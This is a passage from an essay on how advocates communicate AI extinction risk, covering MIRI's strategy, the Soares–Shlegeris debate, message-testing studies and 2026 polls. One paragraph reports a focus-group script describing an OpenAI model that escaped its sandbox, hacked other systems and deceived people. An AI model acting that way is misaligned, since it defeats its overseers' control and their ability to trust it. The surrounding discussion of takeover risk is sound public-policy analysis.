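Some commenters thought that hiding strange beliefs could be a tactical mistake. A vegan who also cares about AI risk can more easily start a conversation with other vegans by being open about veganism. Bostrom seemed to have gained prestige by taking on many controversial ideas at once. Mormonism grows while asking a great deal of its members, though another commenter pointed out that Mormons are otherwise quite conventional. These examples are hand-picked successes, and nobody in the discussion counted the eccentric people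 who failed.

The objections about honesty are harder to answer. One commenter worried that people who keep hiding a belief may end up losing it. Another imagined defending a basic income to liberals by citing poverty and to conservatives by citing responsibility, then being taken for a "duplicitous snake" when the audiences compared notes. A third proposed pretending to be unconvinced of an idea and then appearing to come round to it, which others called lying. Wildeford had recommended only choosing which true beliefs to emphasise. A speaker can do that honestly, but a selection that leaves a false picture would still fail Yudkowsky's test of invariance under the whole story.

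Wildeford's post does not mention the 1999 scale. It names idiosyncrasy credits as the related idea, so weirdness points, too, only resemble shock levels.

### What machine learning researchers liked in 2022

Almost all of this advice rested on anecdote. In December 2022 Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reported a small pilot study with Collin Burns. They had about 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021 read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

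The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked near the bottom, and Carlsmith's talk on the existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, though effective altruists tended to admire both. In their written answers, the researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fears, and asked for empirical evidence.

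This may be weaker support for gentle introductions than it looks. A reader commenting on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and never explicitly raises existential risk. Researchers may have liked his posts because they contained little to dispute. Gates and Burns also did not ask whether anything had changed the researchers' minds, so a text could have won without being about AI risk.

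Gates's own talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. It was about interviews with roughly a hundred AI researchers, so it could address objections the audience was likely to have. Its ranking fits the advice to start from what listeners already accept better than it fits a limit on how strange the conclusion can be. This is only one talk, though, and the participants knew Gates was running the survey.

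The rankings are also uncertain. The two best-liked texts averaged 5.7 and 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time if researchers liked them equally. Everyone received the texts in the same order with the authors' names attached, so the researchers may partly have been rating reputations. Nobody measured what the participants could contemplate calmly, so we can't tell from the survey whether the unpopular texts were too many shock levels up or just not to an engineer's taste.

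One commenter still thought material like Steinhardt's was useful. An uncontroversial text might get researchers thinking about the subject, so that a year later they would be more open to the argument about existential risk or even reinvent it. Another commenter found this alarming because the same method could make false arguments as convincing as true ones. The first replied that people who think AI is safe were welcome to use it too. That is fair among people who know about the method, but researchers who have read only the uncontroversial text don't know it is being used on them, so they can't agree to it.

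## The dispute over plain warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2000 he had meant to leave the general public until last and avoid a controversy, but now he wanted one, and he told *TIME*'s general readership the most alarming thing he believed without preparing them for it.

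His institute turned this into a policy. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme. Advisers had given MIRI the weirdness-points advice, telling it to protect its credibility by not sounding weird. MIRI refused, partly because other groups were already taking that approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. It also thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. But its main reason was that it was asking for so much. Legislators normally compromise, and MIRI expected them to pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not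 intend, would kill everyone, "including their children".

The strategy keeps the staged approach of the 2000 plan. MIRI pictured a newcomer hearing about the danger on a talk show or social media, then looking up a website or a short book, and turning to a detailed online reference for the nuances the book leaves out. This resembles Yudkowsky's sequence of first-, second- and third-step documents, except that the most frightening claim now comes first instead of last.

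### The case for courage

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners notice how a speaker feels about a claim, so they are more likely to take seriously the belief that AI could kill everyone if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, and more likely to treat it as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it. By courage he means what a speaker says more than the tone, and he grants that arrogance annoys people. He objects to speakers who fear superintelligence but talk instead about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons because that sounds more respectable.

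Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years. The 1999 list places politicians at SL0, but this official was at a far higher level than the advocates had guessed.

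An official who has dinner with people worried about AI is probably not typical, though. This one also held the view before anyone at the table spoke bluntly. Some people have suggested to Soares that officials just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

Nate Soares could share more about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published in September 2025. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with only a slight personal connection to Soares or Yudkowsky, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to endorse it publicly. Those who did endorse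 it also had a whole book to take them through each step of the argument, which is the usual remedy for inferential distance, so their praise is weaker evidence of how people respond when someone makes the same claim in one sentence at a hearing.

Soares also blames softened messages for weak laws. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had not understood its purpose. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance objecting that regulation would put America behind China or protect established technology firms,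 as if AI were a normal industry. He thinks people find it "fishy" if drafters believe that everyone might die but ask only for annual reports.

Soares admits that he and his friend each took the veto as support for what they already thought. A politician can also understand the extinction argument and still worry about China. Shortly after Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about runaway AI, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

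### Starting nearer the listener

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Soares in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and will feel less free to object. Within a single conversation, he tries to signal which claims are easier to accept without hiding any of them, so that "AI is a huge deal" sounds like a smaller step than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

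Shlegeris also thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly about extinction. He remembered telling the drafters that such a bill would probably be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation. They seem to disagree less about the votes than about whether a bolder bill would have been worth proposing even if it failed.

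In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want campaigns to start with harms people already worry about, such as lost jobs and chatbots that damage children. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They expect a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch the public's attention but then be dismissed by most people. They take the extinction risk seriously, and hope that people with different grievances will together demand safety testing, audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They concede that the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots, and that they have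 no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

Another commenter on Soares's post had seen a similar approach fail. This person had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and had expected people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction argument later. PauseAI got the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Its campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does. PauseAI's experience suggests that talking about present harms is not an easy way to interest people in the extinction argument, though another group might do it better.

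Shlegeris's approach does well on honesty by Yudkowsky's test of invariance under the whole story, because the listener hears the alarming part in the same conversation. But a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and later learns that its organisers were mainly trying to prevent extinction might reasonably feel used. Organisers could avoid this by stating that aim at the start, though they would then lose some of the benefit of leaving extinction until later.

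### Disagreement about the danger itself

Some critics object to what Yudkowsky and Soares claim rather than how they present it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges each step in their argument, from explosive growth in machine intelligence to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. If he is right, introducing the idea gradually would only help people accept something false.

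Other people think the danger is real but smaller, so a plain statement of their view includes qualifications. One commenter, arguing from the view that the risk is around 25%, wouldn't say that the race to build superintelligence "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly managed stop could make things much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently opposed the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

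Soares's position allows for that, since he asks people to say what they actually believe. His charge of cowardice applies only to those who privately believe something much worse than they say. MIRI reports that many people at other organisations do this but gives no count, and a listener can't tell from a mild statement whether the speaker privately believes something worse.

### Message tests

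Critics often complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which stayed higher throughout. This weakens one objection to plain warnings, though the greater concern about present harms also gives some support to starting with those.

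Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Nobody saw a message about existential risk on its own, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

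The consultancy Engagious tested something closer to a full graduated pitch, using scripts that began with present problems and built up to catastrophe and regulation. Its report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to the scripts. In the first round, the section on catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which counts against Soares's advice to cite the heads of AI labs.

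For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had recently escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found the future risks much more plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not test a version that opened with catastrophe, so the result can't show that the gradual order helped. Participants supported the proposed policies, such as safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This counts against the claim that only the full message will work, though these policies are far milder than a worldwide shutdown.

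*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a "Doomsday" packet as a secondary part of its experiment. After reading the packet's excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, 97 people thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to superintelligence, was inconclusive. The other packets were neutral explanations, so the experiment could not compare the Doomsday packet with a milder warning. Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading safety articles, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had an effect.

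Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience when Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard that March. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 gave usable answers both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people who knew less about the subject moved more:

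| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The newcomers heard the full claim at once and none of them became more sceptical. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and although they knew less about the subject, their estimates beforehand were about as high as everyone else's. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and anyone Soares had put off could easily be among them. There was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

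This is the closest thing here to a test of the gap between message and audience. Unlike Bochner and Insko, who varied the gap in 1966 using hours of sleep, none of these researchers varied it deliberately. They also measured opinions and preferences, while the one-level rule is about fear. Engagious mentions that many participants were "horrified" by the escape story, but only in explaining why the new script worked.

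### Where audiences stand in late 2026

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten our existence as seemingly the "most outlandish" claim about AI, one that readers would probably take for science-fiction hype. By August 2026, AI executives were flooding Washington with rival blueprints for superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The next month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist calling it "absurd" to race ahead at all costs. In November, Axios reported on a public argument among AI leaders over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligence.

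Most Americans are worried too. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In a separate poll the next month, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

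It is hard to say how much of this the plain speakers achieved. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. The increase came soon after the release of ChatGPT, and before MIRI's new strategy or the book. This timing fits Shlegeris's view that improvements in AI, more than courageous advocates, have changed what people in Washington will discuss. But Pew's question is not about extinction, and opinion on that may have changed differently.

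The order of the levels no longer matches what people hear about. Superintelligence, at SL4, is front-page news, while uploading and nanotechnology, at SL3, are not. Many people must now have an opinion on superintelligence without having considered uploading, so a speaker has no obvious reason to explain uploading first. In the Engagious groups, plausibility didn't follow the order of the levels either. Participants took the threat from AI seriously but didn't believe an optimistic script's promises of exponentially improving health and longevity, which point towards SL2. Somebody can find a very long life implausible and still be comfortable thinking about it, though, so the order might still hold as a ranking of what disturbs people.

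The public may also have reached only the most familiar part of SL4. Engagious participants compared the escape story to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a hostile machine in a film is much less strange than a mind that takes the Solar System apart. The Quinnipiac question didn't mention superintelligence, so someone worried about AI-controlled weapons could have answered "very concerned".

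The scale measured calm, so by Yudkowsky's definition a person who is very concerned about superintelligence is not at SL4, however well they understand it. Familiarity doesn't seem to be producing calm. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, though a comparison between countries can't show that using AI causes the fear.

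Some people do seem unmoved. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. They might be composed, they might not have thought about what their answer meant, or they might feel helpless. One reader of Soares's post, who described feeling "blood chilling dread" at AI headlines, thought most people lose interest once they see that they can't influence anything. Voters may rank the cost of living above extinction because they think politicians can do something about prices.
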